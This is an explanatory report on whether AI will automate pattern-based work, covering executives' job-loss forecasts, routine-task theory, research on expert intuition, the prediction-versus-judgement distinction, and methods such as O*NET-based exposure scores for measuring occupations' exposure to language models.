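# AI and the automation of pattern-based work: expectations and the evidence on exposed occupations

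## What is the claim that AI will automate pattern-based work?

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. For most of the industrial era, it was most extensive in work that engineers could write out as explicit steps, such as stamping a part or adding up a ledger. Economists later based the routine-task theory of employment on this observation. Machine learning loosened that limit, because a learning system derives its response from many examples and needs no written steps. For this reason, some technologists, investors and company heads expect AI to take over pattern-based work, which consists mainly of recognising a familiar kind of case and applying a response learned from earlier cases. A junior lawyer who reads contracts for unusual clauses does a good deal of this work. On this view, a doctor who looks at a rash and a bricklayer who sees that a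 row of bricks is no longer level do too. The claim is that software alone will take over desk work, while surgery and bricklaying will require AI combined with robots.

### Occupations, tasks and exposure

Researchers who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, or units of work. A paralegal, who supports lawyers, has tasks that include sorting documents by their relevance to a case, checking the citations in a brief, drafting routine filings, interviewing clients, and keeping track of court deadlines. Much of the research on AI and jobs starts from the lists in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they need.

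Exposure is the degree to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, code and use software tools. If such a model could check citations and draft filings in a fraction of the usual time, paralegals are highly exposed to language models. High exposure does not necessarily mean that firms will employ fewer paralegals. A model that does well in a trial may still cost more than a paralegal when the cost of a lawyer's review is included. A firm that saves money with the model may take on more cases and dismiss nobody. Exposure, demonstrated ability, profitable use and job loss are four separate things, and public debate often confuses them.

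A firm can also use the same software either to automate a task or to augment the worker who does it. The software might check citations in a paralegal's place, or it might flag likely errors and let her decide which ones to correct. In May 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, showed people using AI mainly for augmentation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected companies to shift towards automation within a couple of years or less.

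### The argument, step by step

Forecasters rarely lay their reasoning out in full. Put in order, it has five premises.

1. Much skilled work consists of recognising cases and applying learned responses. This is doubtful wherever a job also calls for judgement, which means deciding what to do when the right answer depends on values, new circumstances or responsibility. The test is whether anyone can divide work into pattern matching and judgement in the first place.
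2. Learning systems can acquire those responses from examples. The evidence here comes from measures of exposure to language models and to computer vision (AI that classifies or measures what is in images or video), and from trials of AI systems on entry-level professional work.
3. Robots can carry the responses out physically. What matters is how robots learn physical tasks, which occupations that exposes, and what robots have managed so far in operating rooms and on building sites.
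4. The machines become reliable and cost-competitive, that is, cheaper than paying a person to do the same task. The trials and the robots' record bear on this too, so long as they include failure rates and the cost of checking.
5. Employers therefore replace people. Here the questions are whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers, and why an exposed occupation can keep or gain jobs all the same.

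Automating desk work doesn't require robots, so a forecast about lawyers depends on fewer assumptions than one about surgeons. An employer who can do a task more cheaply may dismiss staff, leave vacancies unfilled, or do more work with the same people, so automation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Job losses in one occupation would cause mass unemployment only if the people who lost their jobs couldn't find other work. Some forecasters predict this as well, and others don't.

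### Who has forecast what

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, applied the argument to medicine in 2012. His TechCrunch essay *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* describes an ordinary consultation in which the patient recites the symptoms, the doctor checks the throat and lungs, and the outcome is usually a routine diagnosis with a standard treatment. Khosla asked whether every diagnostician needs more than ten years of training if a doctor can reach the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time from so little. He expected that within 10 to 15 years software on a phone would give a far more accurate opinion than the average physician, and that patients would eventually not need the average doctor for 90 to 99 percent of their medical needs. He thought the best 10 or 20 percent of doctors would remain necessary for at least two decades, and surgeons "for a little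 while".

At a health conference in San Francisco on August 28, 2012, Khosla said more bluntly that machines could replace 80 percent of doctors (HIT Consultant, 2012). Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who attended, also reported the claim. Slides from his firm, Khosla Ventures (2019), applied the figure to doctors' work rather than their number, with machines replacing 80 percent of their "diagnosis, prescription, monitoring". Khosla allowed that he would be wrong about the timing and details, though "directionally right".

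Martin Ford, an American futurist, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that automation threatened jobs across the whole economy. He included paralegals, journalists, office staff and programmers among the threatened workers, and feared massive unemployment and a collapse in consumer spending. He still held this view in August 2026, when he wrote in the magazine In These Times that these technologies are "destined to displace human labor". The essay, *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, gives the timeframe as "the coming years and decades", which is too vague for any one year's employment figures to count as evidence against his prediction.

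Amodei's forecast is much easier to check. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He was referring mainly to technology, finance, law and consulting. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet and restated the forecast, once as jobs that AI could "displace" and once as jobs "being disrupted". These claims differ, because a disrupted job may survive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar...*, reported his later statements. In May 2026 Amodei described workers becoming ten times as productive by concentrating on the 10 percent of a job that machines leave them. In June he warned again that lasting job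 loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

Jim Farley, who runs Ford, went further than Amodei in June 2025, when he said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S.", not just entry-level staff. In early December 2026, Kai-Fu Lee, an AI entrepreneur and former head of Google in China, said that "40 percent would be a very conservative estimate" of the share of all jobs that AI would take, because language models and agents had advanced faster than he had predicted (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Boss Says AI Will Replace Over 40 Percent of All Jobs*).

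Elon Musk has made the boldest forecast about physical work. In a post of April 27, 2025, which Benzinga reproduced, he wrote that robots would surpass good human surgeons "within a few years" and the best ones in about five. His evidence was that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, had to use a robot to insert electrodes because no human could reach the necessary speed and precision. Inserting electrodes is a much narrower task than general surgery. By January 2026 he had shortened his timeline. eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026) covered a podcast interview in which he said that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, could outdo human surgeons within three years, and that there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped before. The Independent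 recounted that he suggested in 2022 that the first production models could arrive the next year, and in 2024 gave 2026 as the target for sales. A health-policy expert told the newspaper that widespread use of robots for major surgery would be "impossible for many, many years". Musk's forecast is about the ability and number of robots. Results from operating rooms can test their ability, but not whether hospitals would then employ fewer surgeons.

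Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks that people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, and he named accounting, law, marketing and project management. The 18 months end in August 2027. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the forecast for Fortune under a headline that replaced "most tasks" with "all white-collar work". This shift from tasks to jobs makes such forecasts hard to compare.

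Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has instead lowered his expectations of job losses. In October 2025 he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. In May 2026 he said that AI would not cause a global collapse in jobs, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026) that he also admitted he had overestimated how fast AI would eliminate entry-level white-collar work.

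Most of these people sell the technology or invest in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft sell language models to the employers whose staff the forecasts concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wants 80 percent of Tesla's value to come from Optimus. Khosla has invested in start-ups that apply AI to radiology, cardiology and mental health, several of which appear in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*. Farley is a buyer, with an employer's interest in a smaller payroll, and Ford writes books. Wilkins records the suspicion that American executives talk up job losses to make their models look powerful. The suspicion has some force, but a seller has an equally clear interest in promising that jobs will survive, because that keeps customers and legislators calm. Amodei has also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their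 models, which would cost his own firm money. A commercial stake is a reason to check a forecast against its date and wording, but it does not show whether the forecast overstates or understates job losses.

### The opposing expectation

Many economists and some of the same executives expect people to keep their jobs because machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Suleyman made this argument four months after his 18-month forecast, in *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, a June 2026 interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder. He objected to the interviewer's reading: "I said tasks. So that does not mean jobs". He argued that sending an email or preparing a slide deck is one part of a role, and that workers who spend less time on such tasks will spend more on the parts that need judgement. The interviewer reasonably replied that if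 AI fully automates most of what a lawyer does within 18 months, the practice of law will look very different, whatever happens to the job title.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI runs, argues that people who fear for jobs have it backwards. He says a job has a purpose, and the worker performs many tasks to serve it. If AI speeds up some of those tasks, an organisation with a backlog, such as a hospital with a queue of patients, can serve more people and will need more staff for the tasks AI cannot do. He cites growth of about 10 percent in a year in software engineering posts and about 20 percent over several years in radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton famously predicted that AI would replace workers. Huang accepts that some occupations will disappear. As 新智元 pointed out, his reasoning also depends on employers spending their savings on more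 output. Where demand is fixed, or where managers use the savings to cut payroll, jobs are still lost.

The number of workers a firm needs after automation depends on demand. Suppose ten paralegals do all of a firm's routine legal work and software takes over 90 percent of it. Each paralegal can then handle ten times as many cases, so the firm needs all ten only if its caseload grows tenfold. If the caseload only doubles, two paralegals can do the work, even though the software does not automate the whole job.

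Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, and that complex work still depends on people to direct the systems and catch their errors. Lichtenberg contrasted this with Amodei's warnings. McCrory's observation is strong evidence that AI was not yet a complete substitute for any kind of worker by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence against AI reducing the number of workers, since an occupation can shrink long before AI can do all its tasks. It also describes how people were using one company's models at one time, and those models keep improving.

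Amodei accepts the usual history of automation but doubts that AI will follow it. In his example, farm machinery first made farmers more productive and better paid. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and people then moved to factories. He gives several reasons to expect worse from AI. It is arriving faster. It also covers so many mental abilities at once that a junior analyst who loses a job in finance may find consulting and law closed too, because they require much the same abilities. Finally, the tasks that AI can't do won't remain available to people for long, because AI companies collect the tasks on which a model fails and train the next one on them. He and Huang disagree mainly on this last point. Workers can specialise in the parts of their jobs that AI can't do, but only if new releases don't keep taking over those parts. Amodei's evidence that they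 will is that developers have fixed past weaknesses within months, though it comes mainly from software and image generation, where examples are plentiful and errors are easy to spot.

He also does not think physical work will be safe for long, since he expects powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them. He is less sure that AI will take over work in which people want to deal with a person. Altman now puts a good deal of weight on that preference. He once let an AI answer his messages under the label "Sam's AI", but soon went back to writing his own replies because people cared about who was replying. In July 2026 he said that people do not really want an AI chief executive, because they want to know who made a decision and whom to hold responsible for it. That would protect people who sign off on work, such as a partner in a law firm, much more than those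 who prepare it, such as a paralegal.

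## Can work be divided into pattern matching and judgement?

Forecasters who expect AI to replace skilled workers and those who expect jobs to survive both need a way to separate pattern matching from judgement. Economists have proposed two. One, from 2003, separates tasks that follow explicit rules from tasks that don't. It has largely stopped being useful, because machine learning can now do many tasks that don't follow explicit rules. The other, from 2018, separates predicting what a situation is from deciding what matters in it. This distinction has held up better, but most decisions involve both, so it is a poor guide to which jobs are safe.

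### Rules and tacit knowledge

The routine-task theory comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane tried to explain why firms that bought computers also wanted more graduates. Computers of that era followed stored instructions that fixed in advance what they would do in every contingency. Autor, Levy and Murnane therefore called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not the task was dull or frequent. Driving in city traffic counted as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules for it, even though most adults do it without much thought.

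They explained why nobody could by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. A driver who can't state the rules she follows can't give them to a programmer. For decades this kept work that almost anyone can do, such as reading a scrawled cheque, from being automated, along with work that takes years to learn, such as medical diagnosis.

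Their model puts the idea into one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. R and C are added together in the bracket because routine workers and computers can do each other's work, so cheaper computers lower the wage for routine tasks. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so it becomes more valuable as the bracket grows. If β is one half and the bracket grows fourfold, an extra hour of non-routine work becomes worth twice as much.

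The authors tested the theory on US jobs from 1960 to 1998, using the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the forerunner of O*NET. Their scores rank jobs by how much of each kind of task each job involves, and a score of 50 is the 1960 average.

| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers | Score in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replace workers | 44.4 |
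| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers | 49.2 |
| Non-routine analytic | Medical diagnosis, legal writing | Make workers more productive | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Selling, managing others | Make workers more productive | 62.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little either way | 41.3 |

Most of this fits the theory. Routine manual work looks almost flat only because it rose until about 1980 and then fell. Non-routine manual work shrank the most, which the theory doesn't explain. The authors estimated that changes in tasks accounted for 60 percent of the shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from occupations that kept their names while their tasks changed, so a count of job titles would have missed that part.

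Autor and colleagues limited their claim to the computers of their day. In a footnote, they set aside pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, because it had played little part in computerisation so far, but it is now central. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, use faces to illustrate the change. People would struggle to explain how they recognise a familiar face, but a learning system can work out which patterns go with which person from pictures paired with names. This difficulty in explaining what we know, called Polanyi's paradox, is no longer a barrier to automation wherever somebody has recorded enough examples of the right answer.

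Computers raised the value of non-routine work because they could replace only routine work. If machines can do non-routine work as well, cheaper machines may push down the pay of diagnosticians just as they pushed down the pay of bookkeepers.

### Expert intuition as recognition

Psychologists have studied skilled work for half a century and found that much of what skilled workers do best is pattern recognition, so they may not be safe from automation either.

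The classic evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore wasn't simply a better memory. Chase and Simon attributed it to his seeing familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units. He also placed about the same share of pieces correctly on positions from games he didn't recognise (79 percent) as on those he did (83 percent), which suggests that he had learned kinds of position rather than recalling particular games.

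The study tested only three players, though its result matched earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, later research found that experts keep some advantage even on random boards. That weakens the claim that experts' memory depends wholly on familiar positions, but their advantage is far larger on real positions than on random ones.

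Professional work outside games looks similar. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on a definition by Herbert Simon, co-author of the chess study, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan, rather than comparing two as he had expected. The plan came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen or imagined. They then imagined carrying it out in the building, and changed or dropped it if it wouldn't work. The plan came from recognition, but testing it took deliberate reasoning about the particular fire. Expert decisions are therefore largely pattern matching, with some checking.

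Nurses in neonatal intensive care could likewise tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, and at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and drew out a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then taught the cues to new nurses. Careful interviewing can therefore put some tacit knowledge into words.

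Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition can be trusted only when the situation offers regular cues to what is going on and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies offer such cues, but share prices don't, because any public clue to a price has already moved it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician seemed to be good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Experts' confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is right either, because wrong hunches feel the same as right ones.

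The same professional can judge well in one task and poorly in another. Auditors do well with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less well at spotting signs of fraud. Physicians and nurses are also better at some of their tasks than at others. Anyone who claims that a whole occupation "needs human judgement" ought to specify which of its tasks people do well.

These conditions apply to machines too, though less strictly. An algorithm needs a sound list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that don't change too fast. Given those, it has the large advantage of treating the same case the same way every time. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A later review of 136 studies, mostly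 in medicine and clinical psychology, found that algorithms did better than human experts in 63, equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

Most of those contests involved weak cues, however, and the algorithms were often wrong, though less often than people. A machine that beats the average clinician on such a task may still be too unreliable to work alone. People do best against algorithms where the cues are good but nobody has recorded them, as with the nurses before the researchers arrived.

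### Prediction and judgement

If machines can learn recognition, the dividing line has to go elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues put it between prediction and judgement. They use "prediction" to mean using available information to produce missing information, which need not be about the future. An example is predicting whether a scan shows pneumonia. They use "judgement" to mean working out the payoffs, or how good or bad each possible action would be in each possible situation.

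Their simplest example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank were certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is unsure, a fraud detector supplies the probability of fraud, but someone at the bank has to judge how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

Surgery shows the arithmetic. Suppose that p is the probability that a patient has a disease, a is the benefit of operating on a patient who has it, and b is the harm of operating on one who doesn't, with waiting as the zero point in both cases. Operating brings an expected benefit of p × a and an expected harm of (1 − p) × b. The surgeon should operate if the benefit is larger:

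p × a > (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to p > b / (a + b)

Suppose a patient has a 0.2 probability of needing an operation. If an unnecessary operation does one ninth as much harm as a necessary one does good, b/a is 1/9 and the threshold is 0.1, so the surgeon should operate. If the harm and benefit are equal, b/a is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so the surgeon should wait. Two patients with identical scans can rightly get different treatment because one dreads surgery more. Reading the scans more accurately would not settle whose view of surgery is right.

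Better prediction does, however, reduce the number of cases in which the choice depends on the patient's values. The two patients, whose thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5, choose differently only when the probability of illness is between those figures. If a more accurate test moves it to 0.02 or 0.95, they will make the same choice. A patient who would refuse surgery even when certainly ill will refuse whatever the test shows, because for her a is negative.

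Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can exercise judgement, because AI had no way, beyond some rudimentary experiments, to work out the preferences people carry in their heads. That was a fair assumption in 2018, but it is weaker for language models, which can ask a patient what she fears and compare her answers with those of many others. Guessing somebody's preferences is itself prediction, to the extent that choices follow patterns.

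Judgement also doesn't have to happen case by case. In the formal framework of *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a person's preferences assign a value to each pairing of an action with a condition, a model turns an image into probabilities, and a rule converts those probabilities into an action. Once somebody has written the preferences down, the remaining steps are calculation. A bank can decide once how to weigh its two kinds of error and apply that decision to millions of payments. Judgement may therefore remain human work but employ very few people.

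In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) confined judgement to decisions whose objective nobody can describe in code. They found that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. They also found that people will hand over some decisions even when human input would improve them, so a human advantage does not guarantee that anyone will pay for it.

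In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgement again, into "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that something could be started or improved, and "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action suits a given situation. In their model, tools always raise the value of opportunity judgement, but they raise the value of payoff judgement only if workers don't cut their own effort too far. Their example of payoff judgement is a physician choosing a treatment after a diagnosis. Much of that is knowing which treatments go with which diseases, and medical records contain many examples. By this report's definitions, a good part of payoff judgement is therefore pattern-based work.

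### Four things people call judgement

The word covers at least four abilities or roles, and the evidence about machines differs for each.

A nurse who sees that a baby is ill but can't say why is using tacit recognition. Machines can do this too, but not where the relevant cues were never recorded or nobody noted how the cases turned out.

Weighing values means deciding how much one outcome matters against another, as in the choice of b/a. A machine can easily apply a set of weights and can often guess the weights a person would choose. But when the patient, the hospital and the insurer disagree, even an accurate forecast of what each of them wants can't settle whose weights should count, because that is a question about authority.

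When sceptics say that machines only repeat what they have seen, they most often mean that machines can't handle new cases. People also struggle with new cases. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience had not prepared them for a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. But good experts can notice when a case doesn't fit. Some physicians, for example, realise that a set of symptoms matches no familiar illness and start a deliberate search.

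The strongest evidence against the sceptics is that AI systems now solve open research problems, including mathematical ones that people had failed to solve for decades. These problems had no known answer, so the systems could not have matched them to one. The usual reply is that the problems, though new, have solutions that can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can fail ten thousand times, lose only time and electricity, and learn from each failure. An emergency department can't work that way, because failures there harm patients. The economist Daron Acemoglu draws a similar distinction in his model of AI's effect on the economy. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), he separates easy-to-learn tasks, which have an objective test of success, from hard-to-learn tasks, which call for judgement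 that depends on context.

The reply explains why AI succeeded so early in mathematics, but it has two weaknesses as a defence of human judgement. First, "easy to learn" is an odd label for problems that defeated the best mathematicians, and it implies that difficulty and novelty do not protect workers. Their protection comes from the lack of a quick test, and employers can often create one by writing down what counts as good work. Second, the tasks that still lack a clear standard are also, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the ones on which human experts get the poorest feedback and have the weakest claim to be good. Workers may keep some of these tasks because no one can measure how well they do them.

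The idea that people should move towards unfamiliar questions still has some support. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) expect the most able people to specialise, in the short run, in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. But this applies to only a small number of people. The paper adds that AI may displace routine workers completely in the long run if its efficiency comes close to that of human geniuses.

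Bearing responsibility is different because it isn't an ability. A court can order a surgeon to pay damages, and a regulator can take away her licence, but software has no money or licence to lose. Better models won't change that, although a legislature could. A hospital or software company can also accept liability without having a person make each decision. Even when a person signs off on a decision, the signature doesn't prove that anybody exercised judgement. Kahneman and Klein wanted human supervision of any algorithm that replaces human decisions, but they also cited evidence that supervisors grow passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in charge, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

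### A triage nurse, a junior lawyer and a site foreman

The 2003 theory classed diagnosis, legal writing and managing others as non-routine. It would therefore have treated the main work of a triage nurse, a junior lawyer and a site foreman as equally safe from automation, whereas the four senses of judgement distinguish between the three jobs.

A triage nurse decides within minutes how urgently each new arrival in an emergency department needs a doctor. Most of this is recognition, and the cues are fairly regular. But her feedback is poor because another team takes over the patient, and she may never hear that a man who seemed to have indigestion was having a heart attack. The hospital's records connect arrivals with outcomes, so a learning system could have better feedback than she does. It might have worse cues, however, if the records include his pulse and temperature but not his grey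 skin or the way he held his arm.

The nurse also weighs values, and the weights change during her shift. On a quiet night, rushing a healthy patient through does little harm. If that harm (b) is 1 and the harm of missing a serious illness (a) is 9, anyone with more than a 0.1 chance of serious illness should go straight in. When the department is full, rushing a healthy patient through delays somebody else. If b rises to 3, the threshold rises to 0.25, and a patient with a 0.2 chance now waits. Software could easily make this adjustment, but the hospital would first have to state how many delays to other patients are as bad as one missed heart attack. The nurse currently decides this without anyone writing it down.

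When a law firm reviews contracts, the junior lawyer does the pattern matching and the partner exercises the judgement. The junior spots clauses that differ from the usual wording. This task is close to ideal for a learning system because the material is already text and the partner's corrections give quick feedback. Whether the client should accept an unusual cap on liability depends on how badly the client wants the deal and how much risk it can bear. The partner and the client decide that, and the partner is responsible for the advice. Software might misjudge a new kind of clause, but so might a junior, who would be expected to refer it to the partner. Her main advantage over the software is that she could become a partner, which a firm may or may not want to pay for.

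The foreman's work is the hardest to divide. He sees that the concrete is late and rain is coming, remembers that two of the crews don't get along, and decides who works where for the next three hours. That decision combines recognition, values and responsibility for people's safety, and hardly any of this leaves a record a machine could learn from. A scheduling program could take over the timetable, but the foreman would still do the rest.

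However, Autor and colleagues warned against assuming that a machine must copy everything a worker does. They pointed out that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make conversation. They also repeated Simon's observation that controlling the surroundings can substitute for flexibility. For example, a builder who has walls made in a factory, where rain doesn't matter and the same crew does the same job every day, removes many of the situations that call for a foreman's judgement without automating that judgement.

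## How is an occupation's exposure to language models measured?

Researchers who measure exposure usually ask whether a language model would make a task much faster, which is a narrower question than whether the task is pattern matching or judgement. Some rate tasks one at a time. Others compare what AI can do with the abilities a job needs, or count what people already use AI for at work. Each method gives an occupation a single score, and small decisions by the researchers can change that score a great deal.

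### The halving test

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), written by three researchers at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania. *Science* published a version of it in 2024. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, which spread through a whole economy.

The team took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET. For each task, they asked whether a person with access to a language model could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality. Quality counted as the same if the recipient of the work would neither notice nor care that a model had helped. Raters then put each task into one of four classes.

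| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse |
| E1 | Direct exposure: a chat tool such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time |
| E2 | Exposure with software: the chat tool is not enough, but software that developers could build on the model would halve the time |
| E3 | Exposure with images: as E2, but the system must also handle images |

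Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the 50 percent threshold was somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. They also suspected that real savings would be smaller than raters estimated, which favoured a high threshold. In a sample of tasks they labelled themselves, those that met the threshold were roughly the ones whose main part a model could do.

A task counts as exposed whether the model does it alone or a person does it with the model's help, so the classes don't separate automation from augmentation. Raters also ignored what the software would cost and whether a regulator would allow it. Nobody timed the tasks, so an E1 label is a rater's opinion about how much time a model would save, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which a model does the work.

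One set of ratings came from people and the other from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, which worked from nearly the same instructions. The authors labelled the activities that clearly need strength or dexterity, and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled most of the rest. These human raters knew language models well but mostly did not know the jobs.

### From task labels to a score for the job

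Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores named after Greek letters. Here, E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, and E2 includes tasks labeled E3.

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound because it counts only tasks that a chat tool can already speed up. Zeta also counts tasks that need additional software, and it is an upper bound because it assumes that somebody builds all of that software. Beta gives those tasks half credit, since building the software takes further investment. Most later research uses beta.

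Consider an invented letting agent, who rents out flats for their owners and has ten tasks.

| Task | Class |
|---|---|
| Write descriptions of flats for advertisements | E1 |
| Answer tenants' questions by email | E1 |
| Summarise references from earlier landlords | E1 |
| Check rent payments against the firm's accounts | E2 |
| Book viewings and repairs in the firm's calendar | E2 |
| Draw up tenancy agreements from the firm's records | E2 |
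| Compare photographs of a flat before and after a tenancy | E3 |
| Show flats to visitors | E0 |
| Hand over keys and test the smoke alarms | E0 |
| Settle a quarrel between neighbours on the doorstep | E0 |

Of the job's ten tasks, three are E1 and four are E2 or E3. Alpha is 0.3, beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and zeta is 0.7. The same job is 30, 50 or 70 percent exposed, depending on the score used.

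None of these figures measures how much of the agent's week the software would save. If the ten tasks take equal time and a chat tool exactly halves the time she spends on the three E1 tasks, she saves 15 percent of her hours. If developers build all the additional software needed and the tools halve the time for all seven exposed tasks, she saves 35 percent.

An occupation's scores also depend on how its tasks are weighted. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually gave core tasks double weight. If the agent's core tasks are the three E0 tasks plus the emails and the rent checks, double weighting lowers her alpha to 0.27, her beta to 0.43 and her zeta to 0.60.

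### What the 2023 ratings showed

The paper's best-known result is that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta, and they would be substantially different under the human raters' other scores.

| | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of an occupation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
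| Occupations with at least half their tasks exposed | 2.3% | 21.6% | 47.3% |
| Workers in such occupations | 3% | 19% | 49% |

The share of workers in heavily exposed occupations ranged from 3 to 49 percent on the same set of labels, depending on whether the measure assumed the use of software that did not exist in early 2023.

Exposure rose with pay, the opposite of what economists had found for machine learning in general. O*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they need. In the lowest zone, where a few months are enough, no workers had a beta above one half. The share was 34.5 percent in the fourth zone and 26 percent in the fifth, which needs four or more years of preparation. The routine-task theory had predicted nearly the opposite pattern for the computers of its day.

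Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored high. Those that depend on science and critical thinking scored low, but that finding applies to the models of early 2023, not to systems that now solve open research problems. A few results looked odd from the start. Barbers, for example, had reasonably high exposure because the method ignored how important each task is to the job, so a barber's paperwork could count for as much as cutting hair. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings hardly changed the overall results.

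The ratings are more than three years old and describe what people expected of GPT-4-generation models. General-purpose AI systems can now use browsers and office software, so much of what needed special tools in 2023 no longer does. Economists were still using the 2023 labels in 2026 because the labels are public and cover nearly every occupation.

### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

An older method ignores tasks altogether. O*NET also rates every occupation on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension, deductive reasoning and trunk strength. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, linked these abilities to common applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation. They asked a large group of people online how far each application related to each ability, and added up the answers to get an exposure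 score for the ability. An occupation's score is the average of its ability scores, with more weight on the abilities it needs most:

occupation's exposure = sum of (ability's exposure × importance × level needed) ÷ sum of (importance × level needed)

Suppose two jobs each need only written comprehension, with an exposure of 0.8, and trunk strength, with an exposure of 0.1. Each ability is weighted by its importance times its level. If an insurance clerk's weights are 9 for comprehension and 1 for strength, her exposure score is (0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 10, or 0.73. If a furniture remover's weights are 2 and 8, the score is 0.24.

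This index does not depend on the wording or completeness of O*NET's task list. It covers AI in general, including image recognition, and does not measure whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Its weakness is that jobs requiring the same abilities get similar scores even when the work differs. A judge and a legal researcher both need written comprehension and deductive reasoning, but only the judge has the authority to rule. The task method can capture this difference because it lists "rule on motions" as a separate task, which a rater can mark as not exposed.

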